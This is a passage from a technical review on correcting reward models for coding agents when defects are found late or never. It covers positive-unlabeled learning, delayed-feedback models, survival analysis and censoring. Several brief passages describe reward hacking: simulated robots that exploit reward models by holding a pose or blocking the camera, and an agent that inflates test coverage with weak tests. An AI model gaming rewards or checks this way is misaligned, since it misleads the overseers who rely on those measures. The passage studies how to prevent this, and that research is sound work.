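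This pattern is plausible for code because a subtle defect may be hard for developers to notice and hard for a model to distinguish from sound code. It is known in the PU literature as the *probabilistic gap*, meaning that positives resembling negatives are less likely to be labeled.

Some methods estimate e(x), called the *propensity*, along with the probability of a defect. These methods need further assumptions because the records show only the product of the two. If developers have flagged 2% of one kind of change, 4% may be defective and half of those found, or 20% may be defective and a tenth of those found. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing approaches either require these propensities or make overly restrictive assumptions about how examples get their labels. In a codebase, information about who uses or monitors the code could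 help separate the propensity from the probability of a defect.

### Positive-unlabeled rewards for robots

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied PU learning to reward models through generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a classifier learns to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behavior for the expert's. This works while the agent is bad at the task. As the agent improves, the classifier is still trained to label the agent's successes as failures, so it starts to rely on irrelevant details of the images.

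Xu and Denil instead treated the expert's demonstrations as successes and the agent's behavior as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. They trained the classifier with the non-negative PU risk and tested it on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking one block on another. The reward models took only images as input, and their training used 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking.

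All the methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, GAIL without extra regularization failed from the start. The non-negative PU version learned faster than a heavily regularized GAIL and nearly matched the expert. It also did much better than GAIL at stacking, but fell short of the best possible performance.

During the lifting task, GAIL's classifier recognized fewer and fewer of the expert demonstrations it had not trained on, while the PU classifier continued to recognize all of them. A reward model for code could make a similar mistake by learning an agent version's style instead of the signs of a defect.

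Xu and Denil also used PU learning to detect when an ordinary reward model was unreliable. They trained a classifier using states with known rewards as reliable examples and the agent's own experience as unlabeled data, then set the reward to zero wherever the classifier labeled the prediction unreliable. Without the classifier, the walking figure earned high rewards for holding a walking pose without moving, and the robot arm earned them for blocking the camera's view of the blocks. With the classifier, the agent learned to stack the blocks, while a similar system that treated all of the agent's experience as unreliable improved at first and then got worse.

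The class prior mattered here too. In the lifting task, a low prior made the GAIL-style classifier label everything a failure, and a high one made it label everything a success. The best value for lifting was 0.5, but Xu and Denil used 0.25 for walking and 0.7 for stacking. They also point out that the share of successes should rise as the agent learns, although they kept the prior fixed. A coding agent has the same problem, because a prior estimated for one version will be wrong for the next if the defect rate changes.

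#### Learning from stored data

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to stored robot data, and the agent tried nothing new during training. This is closer to learning from a project's history. Each of four robot-arm tasks had 8,000 recorded attempts, and about a quarter succeeded. They labeled a random sixteenth of the successes and left everything else unlabeled.

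The table gives the average score on two of the tasks. All four rows use the same training algorithm and differ only in the rewards.

| Reward for the recorded attempts | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for labeled successes, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned by a classifier without PU | 173 | 232 |
| Learned by a classifier with PU | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

PU learning helped on both tasks, but most of the gain on the sliding task came from learning a reward instead of assigning zero to every unlabeled attempt. Żołna and colleagues fixed the prior at 0.5 even though far fewer attempts succeeded, so a rough estimate of the prior can still be useful. To limit memorization, they trained the reward model on half of the unlabeled data, then used the model to score all of the unlabeled data. A trainer could split a project's merged changes the same way.

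#### Labeled failures instead of labeled successes

The labeled examples are successes in both robot studies but failures in a project's history. The formulas work equally well either way. Naive labels give a robot no reward for an unlabeled success, so it misses a chance to learn. With a coding agent, they give full reward for an unflagged defect, which teaches the agent to repeat it.

Żołna and colleagues chose their labeled successes at random, so the main PU assumption held by design. Developers do not find defects at random, so the results for code could be worse.

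A trainer who audits unflagged changes may also have examples of changes that reviewers judged sound. Xu and Denil derive a version of the risk that uses known examples of both classes along with unlabeled ones, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Positive-unlabeled learning for language models

Several recent studies apply PU learning to language models. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats a stronger model's answer as the positive example and a small model's own attempts as unlabeled. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies PU learning to evaluation, with human-verified preferences as the positive examples.

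The X-ray study by Kobayashi and colleagues is closer to hidden defects, because its labeled class is also a problem that people often fail to record. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of images, at least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32 cases, and the original reports had not mentioned it in 14 of those.

Kobayashi and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In each pair, one report mentions a finding and the other omits it. Standard DPO favors the report that omits the finding whenever the original did not mention it. Their version replaces that loss with the unbiased PU risk and ensures that every training batch contains some labeled positives. A coding agent's training batches would need the same guarantee, since at a revert rate of 1.1% a random batch of 64 changes would often contain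 no reverts.

When up to 30% of known findings were hidden at random, the PU version still reported about 76% of the findings present, while standard DPO reported fewer as more were hidden. On real reports, PU learning improved the detection of omitted findings overall but did not help with enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the enlarged hearts doctors mentioned looked different from those they left out, so the omissions were not random. The sample was too small to establish the benefits for the other findings with confidence.

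*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses uneven labeling in reward models trained on actions such as copying a chatbot's answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy, just as a change gets a flag only if it is defective and someone finds the defect. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict whether the user likes the answer and another to predict whether they would act on it.

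To test it, they took three datasets with known ratings and simulated which good answers users would copy. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers not copied treated as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased PU | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative PU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
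| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Even the simpler PU methods did better than training on the naive labels on all three datasets. In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of whether models avoid harmful outputs, compared with 0.84 for the same model trained with naive rewards.

The method's two networks receive the same input, and only the product of their predictions is fitted to the data. Swapping the predictions would fit the data equally well, so the data alone are not enough to tell which network has learned quality and which has learned the tendency to copy, a weakness that matters for code. Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased, but only if the estimated probabilities are already correct. Merged changes have an advantage here, because a change's age affects whether someone has found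 its defect but not whether it has one.

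## Separating "not yet found" from "never defective"

Delayed-feedback models use the age of each change to jointly estimate the probability that it is defective and the time people take to find the defect if there is one.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, introduced the approach for online advertising. The event of interest there is a *conversion*, such as a purchase that follows a click on an ad. Conversions can arrive up to a month late, so a recent click without a purchase may come from someone who will never buy or from someone who has not bought yet. Each part of the problem has a counterpart in code:

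| Advertising | Code |
|---|---|
| A user clicks on an ad | Maintainers merge a change |
| The user buys something | Someone finds a defect and traces it to the change |
| Time from click to purchase | Discovery delay |
| Click without a purchase so far | Unflagged change |
| User who will never buy | Sound change |

### The likelihood

Let p be the probability that a change is defective, given its features. Let G(t) be the probability that a defect is still undiscovered t days after the merge, which is 1 − c(t) in the earlier notation. Let g(t) be the probability density of the discovery delay.

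A change flagged at age t had a defect, and the discovery took exactly t days, so its factor in the likelihood is p · g(t). An unflagged change of age t is either sound, with probability 1 − p, or defective and undiscovered, with probability p · G(t). Its factor is the sum of the two:

L = ∏ (flagged) pᵢ · g(tᵢ) × ∏ (unflagged) [1 − pᵢ + pᵢ · G(tᵢ)]

A deleted change contributes the second factor, with t set to its age at deletion. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) describe Chapelle's version in *Display advertising*. In it, p comes from a logistic regression, and the delay is exponential with a rate λ that also depends on the features, so g(t) = λ exp(−λt) and G(t) = exp(−λt).

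On the day of the merge, G is 1, so the factor for an unflagged change is 1 whatever p is, and the change has no effect on the fit. Once the change is so old that G is almost 0, the factor is almost 1 − p, which is what an ordinary "clean" label would contribute. The change's influence grows gradually in between, whereas with a fixed waiting period it would start all at once.

Medical statisticians call this a *mixture cure model*. Some patients are cured and never relapse, others relapse after a delay, and a patient who is well at the last visit could belong to either group. A sound change corresponds to a cured patient. The share of unflagged changes levels off at 1 − p, which is 0.8 in the running example.

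### The probability of a hidden defect

Dividing the second part of the unflagged factor by the whole gives the probability that an unflagged change of age t is defective:

P(defective | unflagged at age t) = p · G(t) / [1 − p + p · G(t)]

The table applies this to the running example, where the mean delay is 90 days, and to the earlier split between complicated and routine changes.

| Days without a flag | All changes | Complicated changes | Routine changes |
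|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 25.2% | 5.9% |
| 90 | 8.4% | 14.8% | 3.1% |
| 180 | 3.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 365 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A complicated change that has gone 180 days without a flag is about as likely to be defective as a routine one after 30 days, so no single waiting period works for both. The speed of discovery matters just as much. If defects took 900 days to surface on average, 90 days without a flag would lower the probability of a defect only from 20% to 18%.

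### Fitting the model

Nobody observes which unflagged changes are defective. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, handle this with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates to calculate the probability of a hidden defect for every unflagged change.
2. Refit both parts of the model, counting each unflagged change as partly defective and partly sound in those proportions.

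In the running example at day 30, starting from the correct defect rate of 20% gives 20% again. The 57 flagged changes plus 15.2% of the 943 unflagged ones make 200 defective changes out of 1,000.

*Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) fits the same two hidden variables with EM while an experiment is still running, then uses the corrected results to decide which option to try next. A team could use this method to divide work between two agent versions.

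The likelihood is slow to maximize, and because it is not convex, a fitting program can stop at a solution that is not the best one. As a shortcut, Safari and colleagues fit an ordinary classifier to the current labels and estimate the delays separately. They then solve for the conversion probabilities that would have produced the classifier's predictions, given each click's age. Without features, this means dividing the flagged share by the average of c(t).

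### Why short follow-up is not enough

In the first weeks, the expected share of flagged changes is roughly p · t divided by the mean delay. Doubling both p and the mean delay leaves that share almost unchanged, so it is hard to estimate either one alone from early data. The table shows the expected number of flags per 1,000 changes for two invented pairs of values.

| Age (days) | 20% defective, mean delay 90 days | 40% defective, mean delay 196 days |
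|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 39 |
| 30 | 57 | 57 |
| 90 | 126 | 147 |
| 180 | 173 | 240 |
| 365 | 197 | 338 |

Suppose the first pair is correct and the trainer has followed 1,000 changes for 30 days. The data will typically be only about 8% more probable under the first pair than under the second. It would take about 25,000 changes for the expected difference in log-likelihood to reach 1.92, the drop that conventionally marks the edge of a 95% confidence interval. But the choice of pair greatly affects the reward, because the probability of a hidden defect at day 30 is 15% under the first pair and 36% under the second.

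The same ambiguity exists in advertising. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *TWICE* that labels collected over a short window cannot distinguish a low purchase rate from slow purchases.

Longer follow-up separates the two pairs, which differ by 67 flags at day 180. The audit of 200 unflagged changes at day 30, described earlier, would separate them sooner, because reviewers would find about 30 defects in the first case and 73 in the second. A third option is to estimate the delay from older changes and keep it fixed when fitting data from a new version, which assumes that the new version's mistakes are found as quickly as the old one's.

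#### Delays taken from recent flags

Averaging the delays of the flags that arrived this month gives a reliable estimate only if the number of merged changes is stable. If merges double every 30 days and the true mean delay is 90 days, most of this month's flags belong to recent changes because there are so many more of them, and the average delay among these flags is only 29 days.

Li and colleagues correct for this bias in advertising. For each new purchase, they take all the earlier clicks of the same type that could have led to a purchase at that moment, weight them by their predicted purchase rates, and compute how probable the observed delay was among them. Leaving out this step lowered AUC on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo from 0.8413 to 0.8397, a noticeable loss given that perfect labels would have raised AUC by only 0.0073 over naive ones. Chapelle's likelihood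 avoids the bias by including the unflagged changes and their ages.

### Delays that are not exponential

If delays are exponential, an undiscovered defect is equally likely to surface on any day, however old it is. The delays Cabral and colleagues measured don't fit this. Camel's median delay was 29 days. An exponential distribution with that median would have a quarter of defects found by day 12 and three quarters by day 58, but in Camel a quarter were found by day 2 and three quarters by day 266.

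The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter k:

G(t) = exp(−(t/a)^k)

When k is below 1, the chance of discovery falls as a defect ages. With k = 0.32 and a = 96 days, a quarter of defects surface by day 2, half by day 31 and three quarters by day 266, very close to Camel's figures. If 20% of changes are defective, the probability of a hidden defect falls to 11% by day 30, 7% by day 180 and 5% after a year. The exponential model gave 3.3% at day 180 and 0.4% after a year, so choosing the wrong shape could make a trainer far too confident in old code.

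Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that advertising delays differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard family of distributions. In code, defect discoveries may cluster after each release. Yoshikawa and Imai allow for such peaks by building the hazard from smooth bumps at regular intervals, whose heights depend on the features.

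They tested this on Criteo's data, training on 50,000 clicks from three days at a time. Log loss, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities, was 0.357 with naive labels, 0.345 with Chapelle's exponential model and 0.344 with the flexible one. On recent campaigns, the exponential model did worse than naive labels (0.369 against 0.282), while the flexible one did better (0.258). But they counted a purchase as a negative if it came after the short test period, so the test partly penalized a model for correctly predicting late purchases.

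A flexible delay curve also makes it harder to separate p from the delay. Data from the first 90 days cannot rule out a group of defects that all surface in the second year.

#### Time buckets

*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) divides a 12-day window into four buckets to avoid choosing a shape. Its network predicts the hazard in each bucket, like the discrete-time survival models described earlier, except that a case without a conversion counts toward a bucket only after the whole bucket has ended.

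Their comparison also shows the error caused by adding positives early while holding back negatives. An ordinary network that did this on Criteo's data gave predictions that differed from the true rate of 4.9% by an average of 3.4 percentage points. With buckets, the average error was 0.3 points. Most of the gain came from correcting the overall level of the predictions. The ordinary network's log loss was 29% lower than that of a constant prediction, and with buckets it was 36% lower. Adjusting the ordinary network's predictions by a single constant raised its improvement to 37%. That adjustment is therefore worth trying before anything more elaborate if a trainer has some fully observed changes.

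#### Estimating an intermediate age

A team that knows the shape of the delay can calculate the result at one age from results at an earlier and a later age. *Personalized Interpolation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this at Meta to turn one-day and seven-day predictions into predictions for any window in between. One of its formulas assumes Chapelle's combination of a fixed final rate and an exponential delay. In the running example, that formula places the flagged share at day 90 60% of the way from the share at day 30 (5.7%) to the share at day 180 (17.3%), which gives the correct 12.6%. A team could use the formula to compare agent versions whose results were measured at different ages.

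### Correcting labels as they arrive

Chapelle's model needs the current age of every unflagged example each time it trains. This is hard to provide in an advertising system that processes hundreds of millions of examples and updates within minutes. Ktena and colleagues note that doing so would require storing repeated snapshots of the data. Several later methods instead keep an ordinary classifier and correct its labels or weights.

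#### Adding a second copy

Ktena and colleagues enter every example as a negative immediately, then add a second copy labeled positive if the event occurs. For code, this would mean labeling every change clean when it is merged and adding a second copy labeled defective if it is later flagged.

If 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, the complete stream has 1,200 records, of which 200 carry the label "defective". A classifier trained on it learns the share b = 200/1,200, or 16.7%. Since b = p / (1 + p), solving for p gives

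p = b / (1 − b)

which recovers 20%. Ktena and colleagues call this calibration. Alternatively, the trainer can weight each defective copy by 1 + p and each clean record by (1 − p)(1 + p), using the classifier's current prediction for p. They prove that these weights push the prediction toward the true value.

Both corrections account for the duplication but not the delay. On day 30 the stream has 1,000 clean records and 57 defective copies, and the formula returns 5.7%, the same as the naive estimate. It gives the right answer only when old flags arrive as fast as new defects enter. If merges double every 30 days, as in the earlier example, the estimate settles at 6.5% instead of 20%. A new agent version has no old flags.

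The method worked well at Twitter, where delays were short enough for Ktena and colleagues to treat labels as final after nine hours. They trained on 668 million video ads and measured how much each method reduced log loss relative to a constant prediction. With a neural network, the reduction was 7.8% for naive labels, 12.1% for Chapelle's loss, and about 13.6% for either calibration or weighting. In a week-long online test that ignored advertisers' budgets, the two corrections raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% and 55%. Ktena and colleagues also tried the unbiased PU loss without the floor that Kiryo and colleagues recommended for neural networks. It did as well as the two corrections offline but diverged after two days online.

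#### Weighting by the chance of being found

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) uses each example once and weights it according to its age. For code, a flagged change would be weighted by 1 divided by the probability that its defect would have been found by now, and an unflagged change by the probability that it is sound. In the running example at day 30, these weights are 3.53 and 0.85, so the 57 flagged changes count as 200 and the 943 unflagged ones as 800. Like the PU correction for age, the weights are unreliable for very new changes. A flagged change would get a weight of about 90 on the first day.

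To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend that data collection ended a week earlier, at a *counterfactual deadline*, and train two classifiers on what happened in the following week. A trainer could similarly pick an earlier date in a project's history and check which changes that were unflagged then have since been flagged.

On Criteo's data, where about half of the conversions came more than a day after the click, log loss was 0.408 for naive labels, 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.393 for the weights. Fitting with the weights took 2.1 hours instead of 140. On the paper's own campaigns, the gain was significant only for the campaign with the longest window, one week. In a two-week live test, that campaign's conversions rose by 31% and its costs by 28%, because the corrected model no longer underestimated purchase rates, which led to higher bids.

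#### Waiting briefly, then correcting

In *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) label each example after a short, chosen wait and add a positive copy if a conversion comes later. Separate classifiers trained on older data estimate the probability that an example will produce a late positive copy and the probability that an example labeled negative is truly negative. The weights depend on both probabilities.

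They trained on one hour of data at a time and tested on the next. The method closed 36% of the AUC gap between naive and true labels on Criteo's data, and 50% on 9.8 billion examples from the shopping site Taobao. Yasui and colleagues' weights did worse than naive labels here, partly because their method never adds a corrected copy of an example when a late conversion arrives. The best wait on Criteo's data was about 15 minutes, by which time only 35% of conversions had occurred, and waiting more than an hour clearly hurt results. In a live test at Alibaba, the value of goods sold rose by 1.8%.

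#### Learning the correction directly

*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate model to estimate the probability that an example without a conversion is a hidden positive. Each such example then enters the training data twice with complementary weights, as in Elkan and Noto's method. The resulting loss is provably unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. The method is designed for systems that retrain daily or weekly on all their data, which is closer to how a team would update a reward model.

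The table shows how each method would treat 1,000 changes in the running example if its probabilities were correct. Every row gives a defect rate of 20%.

| Method | Records with the label "defective" | Records with the label "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Ktena and colleagues, after all flags arrive | 200, weight 1.20 | 1,000, weight 0.96 |
| Yasui and colleagues, at day 30 | 57, weight 3.53 | 943, weight 0.85 |
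| Yang and colleagues, 30-day wait, after all flags arrive | 200, weight 1.14 | 943, weight 0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, at day 30 | 57, weight 1, and 943, weight 0.15 | 943, weight 0.85 |

Yasui and colleagues' method compensates for hidden defects by weighting flagged changes more heavily, so a kind of mistake that nobody has flagged yet gets no weight as a defect. Wang and colleagues' method, in the last row, gives every unflagged change some weight as a defect, although its estimate for an unfamiliar mistake may still be poor.

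Wang and colleagues averaged results over four network designs on three weeks of Criteo data. Their method closed 78% of the gap in AUC between naive and true labels, and 83% of the gap in log loss. It was less successful with slow conversions, where the correction model's AUC for recognizing hidden positives fell to 0.78 for the slowest fifth, from 0.87 for the fastest.

The counterfactual deadline is part of the reason, because the correction model trains on positives still hidden at the real deadline as if they were negatives. A week was the best interval for Criteo. In the running example, rewinding the history by 90 days would reveal only 63% of the defects that were hidden on the earlier date. The correction model would then estimate that 9.6% of 30-day-old unflagged changes are defective, when the true figure is 15.2%.

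### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues tested TWICE and ten earlier methods with the same hourly updates, on Criteo's data and on 174 million clicks from an industrial advertising system. TWICE learns purchase rates from each click's status after a short wait (one hour by default). It learns delays separately, using purchases as they arrive. The table shows how much of the gap in log loss between naive and true labels some of the methods closed.

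| Method | Criteo | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle | 24% | 5% |
| Yasui and colleagues | 43% | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues | 54% | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | 64% | 50% |
| IF-DFM, which estimates the effect of reversing a label | 68% | 62% |
| MISS, which combines several observation windows | 70% | 69% |
| TWICE | 90% | 90% |

In a live test on Kuaishou's advertising system, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over a method similar to Yasui and colleagues'. Separating the two parts seems to matter, because AUC on Criteo's data fell by 0.0018 when late purchases could also update the purchase-rate model. It fell more than when Li and colleagues removed the correction for changing traffic.

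Results for Chapelle's model vary widely, even on the same dataset. The table gives log loss, where lower is better. The studies used different samples and networks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Training | Naive labels | Chapelle's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasui and colleagues | Three weeks at once | 0.4076 | 0.3989 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three weeks at once | 0.4505 | 0.4378 |
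| Li and colleagues | Hourly updates | 0.3996 | 0.3970 |
| Yang and colleagues | Hourly updates | 0.4047 | 1.2599 |

Yang and colleagues attribute their result to a failure to converge. Since Li and colleagues got a small improvement in a similar setting, the problem is probably the fitting rather than the model's assumptions. Anyone training with this likelihood should fit it from several starting points and check that it beats naive labels on old changes.

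### What may not carry over to code

Purchases are easier to observe than defects. Criteo counts only purchases within 30 days of the click, so after 30 days every label is final. Defects have no such cutoff, as the long delays in finding Linux vulnerabilities showed.

The model also treats changes with untraceable defects as sound. Suppose 20% of changes are defective but only 70% of defects are traceable. With enough data, the model will estimate p as 14%, the probability that a change will ever be flagged. After a year without a flag, it will estimate the probability of a hidden defect as 0.3%, when the true figure is about 7%. An audit of old unflagged changes can reveal this error, but longer follow-up cannot.

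Chapelle's model also assumes that the underlying rate stays constant and that a conversion is never undone. The constant-rate assumption fails when the agent changes, unless the model includes the agent's version as a feature. The assumption of permanence can fail because developers sometimes restore a change after reverting it by mistake. A flag may also arrive after a chain of delays, in which a user reports a bug, a developer fixes it and a program traces the fix back to the change. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses chains of delays in advertising.

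Advertising also supplies more data. Conversions can be rare, at about 0.5% of clicks in Wang and colleagues' production data, but 2.4 million clicks still yield some 12,000 of them. At a revert rate of 1.1%, a team would need more than a million merged changes to collect as many reverts. A team with 10,000 changes can store the age of each one and refit the whole model whenever a flag arrives, so it has little need for the streaming shortcuts. The full likelihood, with a Weibull delay and a few well-chosen features, is a more sensible place to start.

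## When some code is watched more closely than other code

A delayed-feedback model can fit a different discovery delay for each kind of change, but only if the recorded features distinguish the kinds. Every method so far depends on a similar condition. Among changes with the same recorded features, people must find defects equally quickly, and the changes whose records end early must be no better or worse than the rest.

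The second half of the condition is known as non-informative censoring. As *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* describes it, knowing when a record ended tells us nothing more about what would have happened next. When that fails, statisticians speak of *dependent censoring*. Software projects can break both halves of the condition:

| Situation | What the records show | Partial remedy |
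|---|---|---|
| Code rarely runs | No flag for a long time | Measure usage |
| A project is abandoned | Days at risk keep adding up while nobody is looking | End the record when activity stops |
| A team rewrites a failing file before anyone traces the defect | The record ends without a flag | Report bounds |
| A team repairs faults with new commits instead of reverting | No revert | Count traced fixes too |
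| Maintainers never merge the change | No outcome at all | Inspect a sample |

The first four situations all make code look better than it is. Suppose two teams each find 100 defects, and one reverts 60 of the faulty changes while the other reverts 10 and repairs the rest. If only reverts count, the second team's code appears to have one-sixth as many defects.

### Two kinds of code with the same defect rate

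Suppose half of an agent's changes go into heavily used code and half into rarely used code. In each half, 20% of changes are defective, but defects are found after 90 days on average in the heavily used code and after 360 days in the rarely used code. The table shows both groups at day 90.

| | Heavily used code | Rarely used code |
|---|---|---|
| Truly defective | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged | 12.6% | 4.4% |
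| Defective among the unflagged | 8.4% | 16.3% |
| Defect rate estimated with one shared label frequency | 29.6% | 10.4% |

A reward based on the flagged shares would favor code in which defects stay hidden. As with versions A and B, dividing both shares by the same label frequency (42.7% here) does not correct this bias. The gap narrows slowly over time. Even at day 360, people have flagged 19.6% of the changes to heavily used code and 12.6% of the changes to other code.

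### How uneven detection is in practice

Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric*, compared crashes with usage in Avaya's mobile apps. In the Android app, crashes rose almost in proportion to the number of new users. In the iOS app, crashes roughly tripled when the number of new users doubled. Among 520 packages from NPM, a registry of JavaScript software, those with more downloads had more reported issues, even after accounting for code complexity. Dey and Mockus warn that ignoring usage would reward developers who work on products with few users. It would also reward coding agents that work on such products.

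Automated testing also affects how long bugs last. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) measured the time from introduction to fix for about 124,000 Linux kernel bugs. The average was 4.2 years in drivers for CAN, a specialized communication protocol, and 1.1 years in BPF, another part of the kernel. Developers test BPF heavily with fuzzers, which are programs that generate many unusual inputs. Some of this gap may reflect the age of the code, since recently added code cannot yet contain a ten-year-old bug.

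How long a defect lasts also depends on its type. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for null-pointer errors. An agent version that introduced fewer null-pointer errors but more race conditions than another could look safer for years, even if both versions worked on the same files.

Tracing bugs to the commits that fixed them adds another bias. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) checked which fixed bugs in several open-source projects were linked to the commit that fixed them. They expected better records for severe bugs, but in three projects the records were worse. In the Apache web server, developers had linked 63% of minor bugs and only 15% of "blockers", the most severe category. A reward model that relied on these links would learn mostly from minor bugs. Links are still incomplete.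 According to Qu, only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix also identify the commit they repair, though some commits that mention a fix may not fix bugs at all.

### Why a good fit does not rule out the problem

A model can fit the data well even when its assumption about censoring is wrong. Suppose that within 90 days developers flag 100 of 1,000 changes and delete another 100. If the deletions had nothing to do with quality and both events happened at steady rates, developers would have flagged about 10.6% of the changes without any deletions. But if teams deleted those 100 changes because they had started to fail, the figure could be 20%, even though the records would be the same.

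Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this ambiguity is general. He considered animals exposed to several causes of death, where researchers observe only the cause that kills first. For any observed pattern of deaths, some model with independent causes reproduces it exactly, so the good fit of such a model is not evidence that the causes are independent.

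The resulting error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, 67% of animals would survive to age 4 if the first cause of death were the only one, but an analysis that assumes independence gives 30%, even with unlimited data. The estimate is too low because animals resistant to one cause died sooner from the other. Deleting failing code instead makes survival look too high.

Extra assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which features that affect the event times are enough to resolve it. *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) instead assumes a mathematical form for the dependence between event and censoring times, then estimates the strength of that dependence with a neural network. Both approaches replace the independence assumption with another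 that the trainer has to justify.

### Bounds instead of a single number

Without any assumption about censoring, the records still limit the possible answers. In the notation used earlier, T is the age at which a change gets its flag and C is the age at which observation ends. The *Peterson bounds* are

P(T ≤ t and T ≤ C) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(min(T, C) ≤ t)

The lower bound counts only observed flags. The upper bound also counts every change lost before age t, on the assumption that it would have been flagged by then. In the example with 100 flags and 100 deletions, the bounds are 10% and 20%. For the ten changes worked by hand earlier, they are 30% and 70% at day 60, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 41%.

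Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025) note in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* that these bounds are usually wide and that the data alone cannot tighten them. They obtain narrower limits on each feature's effect by assuming a form for the effect of the features and combining the bounds across all feature values. Their method can bound a Cox hazard ratio without assuming anything about why records end.

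The width of the Peterson bounds at age t equals the share of changes lost from observation before t without a flag. A trainer can narrow the bounds by applying the worst-case assumption only to changes that teams deleted, rewrote or abandoned. Records that end on the download date are less of a concern, provided the model accounts for differences between agent versions.

These bounds concern flags, so they don't account for undiscovered defects in code that is still there. To account for those, the trainer can try a range of label frequencies. Suppose people have plausibly found between 20% and 60% of the defects in the rarely used code by day 90. The 4.4% flagged share then implies a defect rate between 7% and 22%. If the plausible range for heavily used code is 50% to 80%, its defect rate is between 16% and 25%. The two ranges overlap, so the flags aren't a firm reason to prefer either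 kind of code.

### Measuring exposure

Better usage data can narrow that range. Suppose the heavily used code runs 400 times a day, the rarely used code runs 100 times a day, and a defect in either takes an average of 36,000 runs to surface. The mean delays are then 90 and 360 days. By day 90 the rarely used code has run 9,000 times, enough to reveal 22.1% of its defects. Dividing its flagged share of 4.4% by 22.1% gives the correct defect rate of 20%.

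The number of distinct users is sometimes a better measure than the number of runs. Dey and Mockus found that how often and how long each person used an app had little effect on crashes once they accounted for the number of users. This is likely because one person tends to repeat the same actions, while new users try different ones. If the logs allow it, the trainer should therefore store both counts.

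If usage data are unavailable, test coverage (the share of changed lines that the tests execute) is a rough substitute. But a test can execute a line without checking its result, and an agent could raise coverage by writing tests that check very little. Measuring coverage with tests that the agent didn't write is safer.

Exposure should affect the predicted discovery delay but not the predicted probability of a defect. Otherwise the model can fit the lack of flags in rarely used code by predicting fewer defects there. This separation is an assumption, since teams may review important code more carefully. Recording whether anyone reviewed a change helps, especially since Xia and Miller found that missing review was associated with more later maintenance of agent code relative to human code.

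If a change has never run, nobody has had a chance to see it fail, so its estimated probability of a defect should stay where it was at the merge, no matter how old the change is.

### Weighting by the chance of discovery

Yasui and colleagues weight each flagged change by 1 divided by the chance of discovery so far, which corrects for differences in age. *Inverse-probability weighting* extends this to differences in usage. At day 90 the weight is 1.58 for heavily used code and 4.52 for rarely used code. If there are 1,000 changes of each kind, with 126 flagged in heavily used code and 44 in rarely used code, the weighted counts both give an estimate of about 200 defective changes.

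Weights can also correct for lost records. If teams delete 40% of prototype changes and 5% of product changes before day 90, each remaining prototype change gets a weight of 1/0.60, or 1.67, and each remaining product change gets a weight of 1/0.95, or 1.05. This restores the original mix of projects, but it assumes that deleted prototypes were no worse than the surviving ones. *A flexible control function approach for survival data* (2024) notes that, in general, the analyst must have observed every feature that links the event time to the censoring time.

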